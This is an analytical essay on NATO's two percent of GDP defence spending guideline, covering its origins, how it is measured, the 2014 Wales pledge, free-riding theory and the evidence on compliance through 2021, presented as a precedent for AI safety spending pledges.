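# NATO's two percent defence spending target as a precedent for AI safety spending pledges

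## The two percent guideline: how it is measured and how it began, 2006 to 2013

NATO's two percent target is a promise by each member to spend at least two percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) on defence. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of 32 North American and European countries that have agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. It cannot levy taxes, and most of its soldiers, ships and aircraft belong to member states, which pay for them out of national budgets. Allies have argued over who pays enough since the early years of the cold war. Defence ministers settled on two percent as a guideline in 2006. Heads of state and government adopted it in 2014, and in 2025 they set a new goal of five percent by 2035.

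The target is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because, since 2023, researchers have proposed that AI developers set aside a fixed share of their research budgets or computing power for safety, and some companies have promised to do so. Such a promise is a share pledge, a commitment to spend a stated percentage of a larger quantity (the base) on one purpose. NATO's members have two decades of experience with a share pledge.

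### What counts, and who does the counting

Allies' percentages are comparable only if they all count the same things as defence. NATO defines defence expenditure as payments by a national government to meet the needs of its own armed forces, those of other allies, or the alliance as a whole. Spending by regions and cities, civil defence, and payments for war damage do not count. Research and development counts even when the project never leads to a piece of equipment, and so do war reserves of finished equipment and supplies. When one ally gives another military aid, only the donor counts it, which prevents double counting. The definition also includes military pensions and some police and coast guard forces, under rules that allies have argued about.

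NATO's figure for a country can therefore differ considerably from the one in its national budget and from those of outside bodies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks military spending worldwide, uses its own definition. SIPRI's *Current military spending versus NATO 2 per cent* (2017) put France above two percent in 2016 and Britain marginally below. NATO's estimates for 2015, as reported in Techau's Carnegie Europe think tank paper *The Politics of 2 Percent* (2015), put Britain above two percent and France below. Part of the difference may reflect real changes in spending, since the figures are a year apart. But when a country is this close to two percent, the choice of definition can determine whether it meets the target.

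NATO (2025) explains in the notes to its annual tables that each ally's defence ministry reports its own current and expected spending. NATO's staff take GDP figures from the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The government being assessed therefore supplies the spending figure but not the GDP figure.

A second complication is that ministries report before the year is over, so their figures for that year are estimates of what the government expects to spend and may differ from the outturn, which is what it actually spent. NATO's *Defence expenditures data for 2014 and estimates for 2015* (2015) appeared on 22 June 2015, with about half the calendar year left. The following summer's edition (NATO, 2016) had a cut-off date of 1 July and again gave the current year as an estimate. The reported share of GDP can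 change afterwards, because the ministry may spend more or less than it planned and statisticians may revise GDP.

A country near the threshold can move above or below it as a result. Techau, using the June 2015 release, counted five allies that expected to meet the target that year, one more than the four his figures imply for 2014 (the United States, Britain, Greece and Estonia). But NATO's *Defence spending sustaining the effort in the long term* (2023) gives three as the starting point for the later rise. Estonia dropped out because NATO's later tables put its 2014 share at a little over 1.9 percent.

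### How the share can rise while spending falls

The formula has two terms:

share = defence spending / GDP

A country can move closer to the two percent target while cutting its defence budget, if its GDP falls faster. If a country with a GDP of 1,100 spends 20 on defence, its share is 20 / 1,100, or 1.82 percent. If a recession then cuts GDP by 10 percent, to 990, and the government cuts defence spending by 5 percent, to 19, the share rises to 19 / 990, or 1.92 percent.

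The share rises whenever spending grows faster than GDP or shrinks more slowly. If the government in the example had frozen its budget at 20, the recession alone would have raised the share above the target, to 2.02 percent. If GDP instead rises by 5 percent, to 1,155, and the defence budget by 3 percent, to 20.6, the share falls to 1.78 percent even though the forces have more to spend. Techau pointed out the recession case in 2015 and added that, in an extreme case, a country could reach two percent while cutting its defence budget.

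The political scientist Sten Rynning argues in *Why NATO's defence pledge matters* that the target's link to economic performance is deliberate, and that a richer country should contribute more while one in recession should try to hold its budget steady. This is a reasonable way to divide a burden by ability to pay. It is a poor measure of whether anyone is better defended than last year, because the amount of money matters for that and the size of the rest of the economy does not.

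Greece after 2008 is a real example. Keep Talking Greece (2016), a Greek news site, reprinted the figures below for defence spending and its share of GDP from NATO's tables. The last column shows the implied GDP, which is spending divided by that share.

| Year | Defence spending (million euros) | Share of GDP (percent) | Implied GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7,311 | 3.08 | 237 |
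| 2010 | 5,966 | 2.64 | 226 |
| 2011 | 4,934 | 2.38 | 207 |
| 2012 | 4,384 | 2.29 | 191 |
| 2013 | 3,999 | 2.22 | 180 |
| 2014 | 3,939 | 2.22 | 177 |
| 2015 | 4,190 | 2.38 | 176 |
| 2016 (estimate) | 4,155 | 2.38 | 175 |

Between 2009 and 2014 Greece cut its defence spending by 46 percent, but the share of GDP it spent on defence fell only from 3.08 to 2.22 percent because GDP was also falling. The GDP implied by these figures dropped by a quarter, from about 237 billion euros to 177 billion. Had GDP stayed at its 2009 level, the 2014 budget would have been 1.66 percent of it, below the two percent guideline. Instead, Greece was one of the few allies that met the guideline throughout the period. Greece also spent 2.38 percent of GDP on defence in both 2011 and 2016, although its budget was 16 percent smaller in 2016.

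Contemporaries read Greece's record differently. The journalist Judy Dempsey (2013), in *Military in Greece is Spared Cuts*, wrote that the armed forces had so far escaped relatively lightly compared with health care, transport and education. By NATO's figures, their funding had already fallen 40 percent since 2009. World Politics Review's *Why Greece Clears NATO’s Defense Spending Target Despite Economic Woes* noted the considerable fall in real investment. It also cited the threat Greece has long perceived from Turkey, another ally, as a reason for its high starting level, and that threat has little to do with NATO's guideline.

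### A commitment to endeavour

The two percent figure was in circulation before ministers formally took it up. SIPRI dates an informal agreement to 2004. In June 2005 a Latvian reporter reminded Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, then NATO's secretary general, that the new member countries had promised to reach two percent by 2008, and that Latvia was spending 1.3 percent. According to the transcript of NATO's *News Conference* (2005), De Hoop Scheffer replied that he would not single out the Baltic states, since spending fell short across the alliance with a few good exceptions. He spoke of "this two percent GDP" as something his audience already knew. On the same day RFE/RL (2005), a broadcaster funded by the US government, described the figure as "tacitly required of all member states" and reported that only a handful of European allies exceeded it.

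NATO took the formal step at a meeting of defence ministers in Brussels on 8 June 2006. Its spokesman, James Appathurai, told reporters that the allies "have committed to endeavour" to meet the two percent target. He described this as "not a hard commitment" but a commitment to work towards the figure, and the first of its kind in the alliance (NATO, 2006). When a reporter asked how many countries already met the target, he said seven. NATO then had 26 members. *Assessing NATO's defence spending plans* (Anderson and MacDonald, 2025), written for the defence publisher Janes, uses the phrase "commitment to endeavour".

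Either way, governments had promised only to try to reach two percent. Appathurai mentioned no deadline or penalty, and a government spending 1.3 percent of GDP had arguably kept its promise if it could point to some effort.

It is unclear exactly where the ministers wrote the promise down. Appathurai attributed it to the Comprehensive Political Guidance, a document setting priorities for NATO's forces over the next 10 to 15 years. But the public version of NATO's *Comprehensive Political Guidance* (2006) mentions no share of GDP and calls only for "sufficient resources". On the same day in June the ministers also adopted a more detailed planning document, the Ministerial Guidance. Two days earlier, John Colston, the NATO official in charge of defence planning, had told journalists in a briefing transcribed by NATO (2006) that this second document was classified. The two percent target may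 be in that document, or it may have been an understanding that accompanied the public text. This matters for France because all 26 allies agreed to the political guidance, but the Defence Planning Committee adopted the classified document without France, which was then outside NATO's joint military structure.

NATO's *Riga Summit Declaration* (2006), issued by heads of state and government in Latvia that November, gives no percentage for defence spending. In paragraph 26, the leaders encourage countries with shrinking defence budgets "to halt that decline and to aim to increase defence spending in real terms". Many accounts nevertheless trace the two percent guideline to this summit. Marias (2025), for instance, writes in *From 2006 Riga NATO Summit to The Hague 2025 NATO Summit* that member countries introduced the commitment there. Techau recalls that a month before the summit the US ambassador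 to NATO, Victoria Nuland, called two percent the "unofficial floor", which suggests that leaders were not about to announce it as a formal commitment.

The mistake probably comes from the political guidance, which included the two percent promise. By NATO's own chronology, member countries agreed on the guidance in December 2005, defence ministers endorsed it in June 2006, and leaders endorsed it at Riga. NATO also published the guidance at Riga, so people can easily link the promise to that summit.

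The defence ministers who made the pledge in 2006 were promising something they did not control, because they do not decide how large their budgets are. De Hoop Scheffer had told reporters in 2005 that every defence minister has a complicated fight at home with the colleagues responsible for education, infrastructure or health. No head of government endorsed the two percent figure until 2014.

### Why two percent

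NATO based the figure on what its members had already been spending, not on an assessment of what it needed. According to Rynning, who gives the fullest account, staff at NATO's headquarters looked back at defence spending from 1991 to 2003 and found that the median was 2.05 percent of GDP, so about half of the allies had already been spending more than two percent. Rynning calls the result a "soft target", meant to get the bottom half to make a greater effort, and NATO's planners thought it easy to reach. SIPRI also traces the figure to NATO's calculation of the median since the end of the cold war.

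Seven of the 26 allies met the target in June 2006, a surprisingly low number given that half the alliance was supposed to have met it from 1991 to 2003. One reason is that spending fell over those years. According to NATO's 2023 article, the allies other than the United States had routinely averaged more than three percent during the cold war, then cut sharply in the early 1990s. The median for the whole period was therefore higher than the level at its end. The alliance had also grown. Seven countries joined in 2004 alone, and new allies tended to lower their defence spending as they joined, according to the same article. By the time ministers endorsed the target, which was based on past spending, about three quarters of the members would have had to spend more to meet it.

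Techau is harsher about the number. He asks why it should be two percent and not three, five or 1.5, and finds no convincing answer. A senior official in NATO's planning division repeatedly claimed that two percent would, almost by coincidence, raise enough money to buy every capability that NATO's assessments found missing. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and outsiders cannot check the claim because the assessments are not public. It seems safer to treat two percent as a round number near the historical middle of members' spending. Such a target is still useful because it is hard to dismiss as impossible when half the group has recently met it, an advantage over a figure from a classified study.

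NATO also had targets for what defence spending produces. Under the political guidance that leaves out the two percent figure, each country should have 40 percent of its land forces ready to deploy abroad, and 8 percent on sustained operations, or planned for them, at any one time. These are output measures, whereas two percent of GDP is an input measure, which counts only the money spent. Leaders had asked for both kinds of indicator at a summit in Istanbul in 2004. By Rynning's count, NATO ended up with 11 indicators. They included the two percent figure and a companion target, which he also dates to 2006, of spending a fifth of defence budgets on major equipment and related research. Most of the others measured whether forces could deploy and keep operating once deployed. Very few people outside defence ministries have heard of the 40 and 8 percent targets. The two percent figure takes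 one division to calculate and fits in a headline, and Techau thinks this simplicity explains why it survived criticism.

### From seven allies to three

Defence spending fell after 2006. The 2008 financial crisis forced European governments to cut their budgets, including defence, and NATO puts the fall that followed at a further 20 percent. Dempsey reports that by the start of 2013 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who had succeeded de Hoop Scheffer as secretary general, was telling audiences that allied spending had dropped by more than 56 billion dollars since 2009. He said nearly all of the drop was in Europe, where budgets were down by 15 percent on average.

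Countries varied widely around these averages. Between 2008 and 2015, Germany cut its defence spending by 4.3 percent, Britain by 9.1 percent and Italy by 21 percent, according to figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies that Techau cites. Over the longer run, total spending by NATO's European members fell by 28 percent, from about 314 billion dollars in 1990, when there were 14 of them, to an expected total of about 227 billion in 2015, when there were 26.

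United States defence spending rose from an average of 3.1 percent of GDP in the second half of the 1990s to 3.4 percent in 2014, while the European average fell from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The American share of NATO spending grew from 59 percent in 1995 to more than 70 percent two decades later. Techau concedes that not all of this money defends Europe, since the United States has commitments in Asia and elsewhere. But the gap was wide enough to become a grievance in Washington.

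Robert Gates, the US secretary of defence, criticised allies' low defence spending in Brussels in June 2011, in one of his last speeches in office. NATO was then bombing Libya, and Gates complained that European air forces had begun to run short of munitions after only eleven weeks against a poorly armed opponent. He said that only five of the 28 allies spent the agreed two percent: the United States, Britain, France, Greece and Albania. He foresaw a "dim, if not dismal" future for the alliance, mainly because he thought Congress and the American public would lose patience with paying for the security of countries unwilling to pay for it themselves. The next generation of American leaders, with no memory of the cold war, might conclude that the alliance was not worth its cost.

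The speech drew wide attention but had no visible effect on allies' defence budgets. Rynning lists four allies at two percent in 2013: the United States, Britain, Greece and Estonia. NATO later counted three for 2014, the same countries without Estonia. Greece still met the guideline although its budget had nearly halved. Fewer than half as many countries met the guideline in 2014 as in 2006, when ministers committed themselves to endeavour to meet it.

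### Free riding as an explanation

Economists already had a theory to explain this outcome. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser published *An Economic Theory of Alliances* in 1966, 40 years before the guideline, to explain why the United States carried such a large share of NATO's costs. Their explanation does not assume that the Europeans were lazy or acting in bad faith.

An alliance protects all its members if it can credibly promise to answer an attack on any of them. Protecting one country through deterrence leaves no less protection for the others, and the alliance cannot easily withhold that protection from a member that pays little. Economists call a good with these two properties a public good.

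A government acting alone buys defence until the cost of another unit equals the benefit to its own country. It leaves out the benefit to its allies, since they do not pay for it. The alliance as a whole would do best to keep buying until the cost of another unit equals the combined benefit to all members, so total spending is too low even though each government acts sensibly. In symbols, if B_i(Q) is the value to country i of a total amount of defence Q, and a unit costs 1, a government acting alone stops when its own marginal benefit B_i′(Q) equals 1, whereas the best total for the alliance is where the sum of B_i′(Q) over all members equals 1.

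The third step concerns size. Suppose two countries have the same tastes, and each wants defence worth 3 percent of its resources. One has a GDP of 1,000 and would spend 30 alone. The other has a GDP of 100 and would spend 3. If they become allies, the large country's 30 also protects the small one. This protection works like extra income, raising the small country's resources to 130, of which it would like 3.9 in defence. It already has 30, so it adds nothing. The large country gets no help and still spends 30. It therefore spends 3 percent of its GDP on defence while the small country spends zero, although both care equally about security. The small country is free riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. The example exaggerates, since every ally with armed forces spends something, but it shows why Olson and Zeckhauser expected larger countries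 to bear a more than proportional share of the burden.

They concluded that appeals to fairness, which NATO's secretaries general have since made, would achieve little, because low contributions followed from national interest and not from a lack of moral seriousness. A better remedy was to change what each member pays for an extra unit of defence, for instance by splitting the cost of additional forces among all allies in agreed proportions. The two percent guideline does not do this, because a government that raises its budget to meet it still pays the full cost of the increase and shares the benefit with its allies.

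Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on figures for 1964 and found, as they expected, that allies with larger economies tended to devote a larger share of them to defence. In a 1980 study, Todd Sandler and John Forbes found that this link weakened after NATO changed its strategy in the late 1960s. The alliance had relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected all members at once. The new strategy gave more weight to conventional forces, and a tank division on one border does little to protect another. Sandler and Forbes argued that much defence spending yields a mixture of shared and private benefits, and that countries pay more willingly for the private ones. John Oneal also found a weaker link in 1990, and attributed part of the change to Greece, Turkey and Portugal, poorer allies that spent heavily for reasons of their own. In 2014, Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu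 examined data for 1999 to 2010 and saw signs that the old pattern was returning in the later years, with the larger and richer allies again bearing a disproportionate share of the burden.

The list of allies that met the guideline in 2013 gives mixed support to the theory that larger allies spend proportionally more on defence. The theory predicts the gap between the United States and the other allies, but size explains much less within Europe, where Estonia and Greece met the guideline while the much larger Germany, Italy and Spain did not. Estonia borders Russia and Greece is in dispute with Turkey, so both had reasons of their own to arm. This fits Sandler and Forbes's amended version of the theory better than the original.

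The behaviour of new members is more telling because it comes close to a test of the mechanism. A country has to earn NATO's protection while NATO can still refuse it membership, but the protection is automatic once it joins. The Latvian reporter's question in 2005 was about promises that new members were already failing to keep a year after the 2004 enlargement. NATO acknowledges that the cuts new members made on joining strengthened the perception of free riding. This evidence is only suggestive, because older members were also cutting defence spending in those years.

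A rival explanation, which does not depend on free riding, is that most European governments did not think anybody was going to attack them. Techau reports that defence analysts believe perceived threat drives military budgets more than alliance pledges or economic health do. In the political guidance of 2006, the document to which Appathurai attached the two percent commitment, the allies judged that large-scale conventional aggression against the alliance "will continue to be highly unlikely". A finance minister looking for savings in 2009 could have cited that judgement to justify cutting the defence budget.

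## The 2014 Wales pledge and its results to 2021

Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 made European governments less confident that they were safe from attack. On 5 September, at a summit in Wales, NATO's 28 heads of state and government themselves adopted the two percent figure for the first time, in what NATO calls the Defence Investment Pledge. Because a president or prime minister can overrule a finance minister, this was a stronger commitment than the defence ministers' promise of 2006, although the wording was still cautious.

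### What the leaders promised

The pledge is in paragraph 14 of the *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014). NATO leaders agreed to "reverse the trend of declining defence budgets" and listed several "considerations" to guide them, which depended on how much an ally was already spending.

Under the 2014 pledge, allies already spending at least two percent of GDP on defence "will aim to continue to do so". If British spending had slipped to 1.9 percent, the government could arguably still have kept the pledge, as long as it had tried to stay at two percent.

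Allies below two percent made three promises:

- They would halt any decline in defence spending.
- They would aim to increase it in real terms (after inflation) "as GDP grows".
- They would "aim to move towards the 2% guideline within a decade". The extra money was meant to help them reach their Capability Targets, the forces and equipment that NATO's planning process assigns to each ally.

Only the promise to halt the decline is unqualified. The promised real-terms increase depends on economic growth, and Techau points out that the leaders did not specify how much growth would count or over what period, which gave reluctant governments a way out. The last promise requires only movement toward two percent, so a country that went from 0.9 percent of GDP in 2014 to 1.1 percent in 2024 would have kept it.

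The leaders also adopted a companion target of spending 20 percent of the defence budget on major equipment and related research. This clause is firmer than the one on two percent. Allies already above 20 percent "will continue to do so", without the word "aim" that appears in the two percent clause. The rest would aim to reach 20 percent or more within a decade, whereas the two percent clause only has allies below its target aim to move towards it.

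Finally, all allies promised to ensure that their forces met NATO's guidelines for deployability and sustainability, meaning how much of its force a country can send abroad and how long it can keep it there. "Ensure" is about the strongest verb in the paragraph, but NATO does not publish the results for these guidelines.

Under paragraph 15, allies would review national progress every year, defence ministers would discuss it, and leaders would review it at future summits. There is no penalty for an ally that makes no progress.

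Accounts from the day of the pledge described it accurately. NATO reported that allies would "aim to move towards" the guideline, and Prime Minister David Cameron used nearly the same words at his closing press conference, which the British government published as *NATO summit 2014* (2014). Later accounts describe a stronger commitment. NATO's *Defence spending* (2023) gives the goal as "at least 2% of GDP spent on defence by all Allies". The ifo Institute in Munich wrote in *Three more countries soon to meet NATO's two-percent target* (2019) that members had committed to spending two percent by 2024. Niklas Potrafke, an economist at the institute, called Germany "far from keeping its promise". Germany was keeping its promise under the text it signed, because its defence spending was rising and edging up as a share of GDP.

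### The record to 2021

For nearly every ally, the verdict depends on which of the two readings is used. In its June 2024 tables, NATO (2024) counted six allies at or above two percent in 2021, up from three in 2014. If all members had promised to reach two percent within ten years, they were doing badly after seven.

The allies did much better against the wording of the pledge than against the two percent figure. In 2014, 24 allies spent less than two percent of GDP on defence, not counting Iceland, which has no armed forces. All 24 spent more in 2021 than in 2014 after inflation, and all except Albania spent a larger share of GDP. Only three of them, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, had reached two percent.

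Results were worse in the early years. Eight of the 24 cut their spending in real terms in 2015, breaching the pledge's clause on halting the decline. According to Techau, many governments had more or less settled their 2015 budgets by the time of the summit, which partly excuses those cuts. It does not excuse Spain's 10 percent cut in 2016.

The table gives the number of allies at two percent and the shares of four countries, all from NATO's June 2024 edition.

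| Year | Allies at 2 percent | Germany | Latvia | Poland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 1.88 | 0.97 |
| 2015 | 5 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 2.23 | 0.91 |
| 2016 | 5 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 2017 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.59 | 1.89 | 0.88 |
| 2018 | 6 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 7 | 1.35 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 0.89 |
| 2020 | 9 | 1.51 | 2.16 | 2.23 | 1.01 |
| 2021 | 6 | 1.45 | 2.09 | 2.22 | 1.04 |

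The number of allies spending at least two percent of GDP can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with commitment to the pledge. Bulgaria was one of seven allies that met the target in 2019. Its defence spending more than doubled that year, to 3.13 percent of GDP, and halved the next. Equipment took 60 percent of its 2019 defence budget, up from about 10 percent the year before, so Bulgaria probably paid for one very large purchase.

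The 2020 peak of nine allies meeting the target was partly due to the pandemic. France increased its defence spending by about 1 percent that year, but its GDP fell by nearly 8 percent, so defence spending rose from 1.81 to 2.00 percent of GDP. If every ally's GDP had stayed at its 2019 level, France and Romania would have missed the target, leaving seven allies that met it. In 2021 economies recovered. The European allies and Canada together raised their spending by another 2.5 percent, but the number of allies meeting the target fell by three.

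Counts for the same year also differ between editions. In March 2022, NATO (2022) showed eight allies at two percent in 2021 and ten in 2020. A year later, European Security & Defence's *NATO Secretary General continues to call for 2% spending target* (2023) gave six for 2021 and ten for 2020, and the June 2024 tables show six and nine. Norway dropped out of the 2020 count when its share was revised from 2.00 to 1.97 percent. Croatia dropped out of the 2021 count, partly because it had spent less than it had estimated. Lithuania had spent slightly more than it had estimated, 1,105 million euros instead of 1,103 million, but its share for 2021 still fell from 2.03 to 1.96 percent because statisticians had revised its GDP upward. NATO acknowledges in a footnote that Lithuania had met the guideline on the GDP figures available in June 2021. A government that budgets for exactly two percent can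 therefore find out two years later that it missed the target.

Latvia made one of the largest increases, tripling its defence budget from 221 million euros in 2014 to 696 million in 2021 and passing two percent in 2018. Latvia borders Russia. It is also one of four allies, with Lithuania, Poland and Romania, that NATO marked in 2022 as having a national law or political agreement that calls for two percent. All four reached the threshold at least once by 2020. Such domestic commitments may bind finance ministers more tightly than a summit declaration does, or governments already determined to spend more may simply be more likely to make them.

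Poland shows how little the threshold itself means. It had 2.00 percent in 2016, which counts, and 1.99 percent in 2019, which does not.

By 2021 Germany had increased its spending by about a third in real terms, to 52 billion euros, but it still needed roughly 20 billion more to reach two percent of GDP. At its average pace since 2014, it would have reached the target in the mid-2030s. Because Germany is so large, it added about 30 times as much money as Latvia did, but of the two increases, only Latvia's raised the number of allies at two percent.

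Belgium at first made little effort to meet the target. Techau reports that in February 2015, five months after the summit, its defence minister said spending would fall to around 0.5 percent of GDP by 2019 and return to between 1.5 and 1.6 percent by 2030. Its lowest share was 0.88 percent, in 2017, well above the minister's forecast, and by 2021 the share was slightly higher than when the government signed the pledge.

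### National plans and pressure from Washington

The Wales declaration gave governments ten years but set no milestones. Techau thinks this let the signatories avoid responsibility, because very few of them would still be in office in 2024 and they could leave the painful spending increases to their successors.

In May 2017 the leaders tried to fix this by agreeing that each ally would draw up a national plan for meeting the pledge. *In defence of the 2 per cent* (Christie, 2017) describes the plan's three parts, which NATO calls cash, capabilities and contributions. Under cash, a government explains how it will move towards the two percent and 20 percent guidelines; under capabilities, how it will invest the extra money in the forces NATO needs; and under contributions, what it will provide for NATO's missions and operations. A government could no longer answer questions about 2024 just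 by saying the date was far away, but it still faced no penalty if its plan was weak or if it did not follow it.

At the same meeting in Brussels, Donald Trump, who had become US president that January, told the other leaders that 23 of the 28 members were not paying what they should, and that many owed large sums from past years. The first claim matches NATO's count of five allies at two percent in 2016. The second has no basis in the Wales text, since no ally had promised money to the United States or to anyone else. In July 2018 Trump proposed doubling the target to four percent.

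Trump's pressure on the allies may have raised their spending, though probably only modestly. Spending by the European allies and Canada rose by 5.9 percent in real terms in 2017, after 3.0 percent in 2016, but about a third of the 2017 increase came from Canada alone. Without Canada, the growth rates work out at 0.4 percent in 2015, 3.4 in 2016, 4.3 in 2017, 5.3 in 2018, 3.8 in 2019, 4.8 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2021. European spending was already accelerating before Trump took office, and parliaments usually settle a year's budget before the year starts, so his influence on 2017 must have been small. Growth was somewhat faster during his term than just before it, which is consistent with his pressure having had some effect.

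### How much the pledge itself did

In its 2023 article, NATO claimed that European allies and Canada had invested an extra 350 billion dollars since 2014 "as a result" of the pledge. NATO does not explain the figure there, but adding up how much more these allies spent in each year from 2015 to 2022 than in 2014 gives 349 billion dollars at 2015 prices.

NATO's calculation seems to attribute all spending above the 2014 level to the pledge, which assumes that budgets would otherwise have stayed flat for eight years. If they would have grown in line with GDP, the pledge added about $190 billion. If governments would have kept cutting, it added more than NATO claims. Continued cuts look less likely because the decline had been slowing before the summit. Spending fell by 2.7 percent in 2012, 1.3 percent in 2013 and 0.9 percent in 2014.

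Blum and Potrafke (2019), in *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?*, try to do better than this. They follow 27 allies from 2010 to 2018 and look at the yearly growth rate of each country's defence share. Their main interest is in what happens when the government that signed the pledge loses power. In simplified form, they estimate:

growth of share = α × below + β × change + γ × (below × change) + controls

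The variable "Below" equals 1 in the years after the summit if the country was under two percent the year before, and 0 otherwise. "Change" equals 1 once a new government with different politics has replaced the one that signed. Blum and Potrafke place governments on a five-point scale from right to left, and call a move of one point a small change and a move of two or more a large one. Their controls include wars, elections, domestic instability, and growth in GDP, population and public debt. They also include an indicator for countries bordering Russia from 2014 onwards, to separate the effect of the pledge from that of fear of Russia.

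They estimate α at 9.8 percentage points. Before the summit, the share of GDP that the average ally spent on defence was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year. After it, allies below two percent whose government stayed in office increased their share by about 6 percent a year, for instance from 1.00 to 1.06 percent of GDP. A large change of government reduced the growth rate by up to 4.8 percentage points, about half the gain. Whether the country moved left or right made no difference. Small changes of government had no statistically significant effect.

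The raw averages for 2015 to 2018 show the same pattern:

| Allies, by position in the previous year | Mean growth of share (percent a year) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 percent, no change of government | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Below 2 percent, small change | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Below 2 percent, large change | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| At or above 2 percent | -0.8 | -0.8 |

In Blum and Potrafke's explanation, a new government loses less by breaking the promise because "it is not their own word they break". This supports Techau's worry about the ten-year deadline. By 2018, 17 of the 27 allies had had a small or large change of government. In a press release on the study, the ifo Institute (2019) quoted Potrafke's conclusion that governments should design agreements so that their successors still have a reason to comply.

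The finding about changes of government rests on few cases. Among allies below two percent, only Canada, Portugal, Spain, Croatia, Denmark and Italy had a large change of government. All six spent a higher share of GDP on defence in 2021 than in 2014, so such a change seems to have slowed progress without ending it. The finding still holds when Blum and Potrafke use SIPRI's figures instead of NATO's.

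The figure of 9.8 points is weaker evidence of the pledge's effect. Every ally signed, so there is no group of similar countries that did not. The comparison is partly with the same countries during the austerity years before 2014, when budgets were unusually tight, and partly with the few allies already above two percent, which had no reason to raise their share.

The effect of the pledge is also hard to separate from fear of Russia. Blum and Potrafke think that Latvia, Lithuania and Norway probably raised spending more because of Russia than because of the pledge. They argue that controlling for a Russian border and for each year separates the two effects. That seems too optimistic, since the annexation of Crimea also worried governments without a Russian border, such as Romania's and Germany's. American pressure is even harder to separate from the pledge, because it fell on the group that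 "below" identifies, allies under two percent after 2014, and because American officials used the pledge as their main argument.

A cruder comparison suggests how large the threat effect was. Between 2014 and 2021, the five allies bordering Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Poland) increased their combined spending by 46 percent in real terms. The other European allies and Canada increased theirs by 27 percent. Even Portugal, one of the European allies farthest from Russia, spent 28 percent more while its economy grew by 10 percent. Proximity to Russia clearly mattered, but something else also raised Portugal's spending. The pledge, American complaints and the end of austerity are all plausible causes.

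### Is a share of GDP worth measuring?

Critics such as Techau make the more basic objection that the two percent figure is almost no guide to the forces a country can field, how ready they are, or whether the government is willing to use them. This objection would stand even if the pledge had caused the entire increase in spending.

Greece and Denmark are a good test of whether the two percent guideline tracks military contribution. In 2014 Greece met the guideline, spending 2.22 percent of GDP on defence, while Denmark spent 1.15 percent. But Greece spent 77 percent of its defence budget on personnel and only 8 percent on equipment. It spent about 41,000 dollars for each of its 107,000 service members, compared with about 200,000 dollars for each of Denmark's 17,000. When Gates criticised the allies in Brussels in 2011, he praised Denmark and Norway, which together had supplied 12 percent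 of the strike aircraft over Libya and hit about a third of the targets. Norway was also well below the guideline in 2014, at 1.54 percent.

The Greek army was there mainly to guard Greece, so this does not prove that it was useless. After Russia annexed Crimea, many allies also wanted more forces that could defend territory at home. Deployability abroad is therefore a biased measure too, since it favours countries with small professional forces and no hostile neighbour. But as a measure of who contributed most to NATO's operations, defence spending as a share of GDP clearly puts allies in the wrong order.

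NATO has better measures than the two percent target. Techau describes a set of 13 metrics, developed in 2011, covering areas including deployability, sustainability and contributions to operations. Officials told him that the metrics put real pressure on weak performers inside the alliance. The results are classified because no member wants NATO to embarrass it in public. Governments accept criticism based on a crude number but not on detailed evidence, perhaps because the crude number is easier to argue with.

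Other critics would keep a percentage but change the base. Techau mentions a proposal to measure defence as a share of government spending, on the grounds that this would better indicate political will. This would at least stop falls in GDP during recessions from distorting the figure, but it would also let a country with low public spending look generous.

Some analysts doubted that allies could spend the money well. Ian Anthony of SIPRI, whom Techau quotes, calculated that Germany would have had to double its defence budget from 37 billion to 74 billion euros, and he expected "inefficiency and waste". This is a good argument against reaching two percent in a year or two, but a weaker one against a ten-year target. Germany in any case raised its spending slowly enough for its defence ministry to absorb the money.

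Christie, who worked at NATO when he wrote his article, argues that critics attack a straw man, because the leaders at Wales agreed to a package that combined two percent with the equipment guideline, the deployability standards and the link to Capability Targets. He is right about the text, but in practice only the percentages for total spending and equipment are public, and outsiders cannot check whether an ally that spends two percent also meets its Capability Targets.

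He also defends the figure as comparable. All allies use the same definition and national statistical offices publish official GDP figures, so there is little room for dispute after the event. That is a fair point about final figures, but politicians argue about estimates, which can change, as those in Christie's own article did. Using NATO's estimates of June 2017, he reported that 21 of the 25 allies below two percent in 2014 would spend a higher share in 2017. According to the June 2024 tables, 15 of them did. Several missed by a hundredth or two of a percentage point, but France, Portugal and Bulgaria were among those whose share had fallen.

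Christie's best argument is that the two guidelines together imply spending 0.4 percent of GDP on equipment (twenty percent of two percent), which he regards as roughly what a country needs to spend each year to keep its forces modern. An ally with a tiny defence budget cannot reach that level by spending a fifth of it on equipment. Luxembourg spent 40 percent of its defence budget on equipment in 2021, but this came to only 0.19 percent of GDP.

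The number of allies spending at least 0.4 percent of GDP on equipment rose from four in 2014 (the United States, Britain, France and Estonia) to 13 in 2021. These counts come from multiplying each ally's defence spending as a share of GDP by the share of that spending that went to equipment. Greece fell short of 0.4 percent in 2014, although it was one of the three allies that met the two percent target. Seven of the 13 allies in 2021, including France, Norway and Croatia, spent less than two percent of GDP on defence, so the headline count of allies meeting that target excludes them.

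The equipment figures also help answer the complaint that the two percent target rewards waste. If governments had met the pledge by raising salaries and pensions, equipment's share of spending would have stayed flat or fallen, but it rose. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, calculates that the average ally spent 13 percent of its defence budget on equipment in 2014 and nearly 32 percent in 2025. Personnel's share fell from almost 60 percent to 35 percent. The equipment average was already about 24 percent in 2021, so more than half of the rise came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In real terms, equipment spending by the European allies and Canada grew by nearly 80 percent between 2014 and 2021, while their total spending grew by 29 percent.

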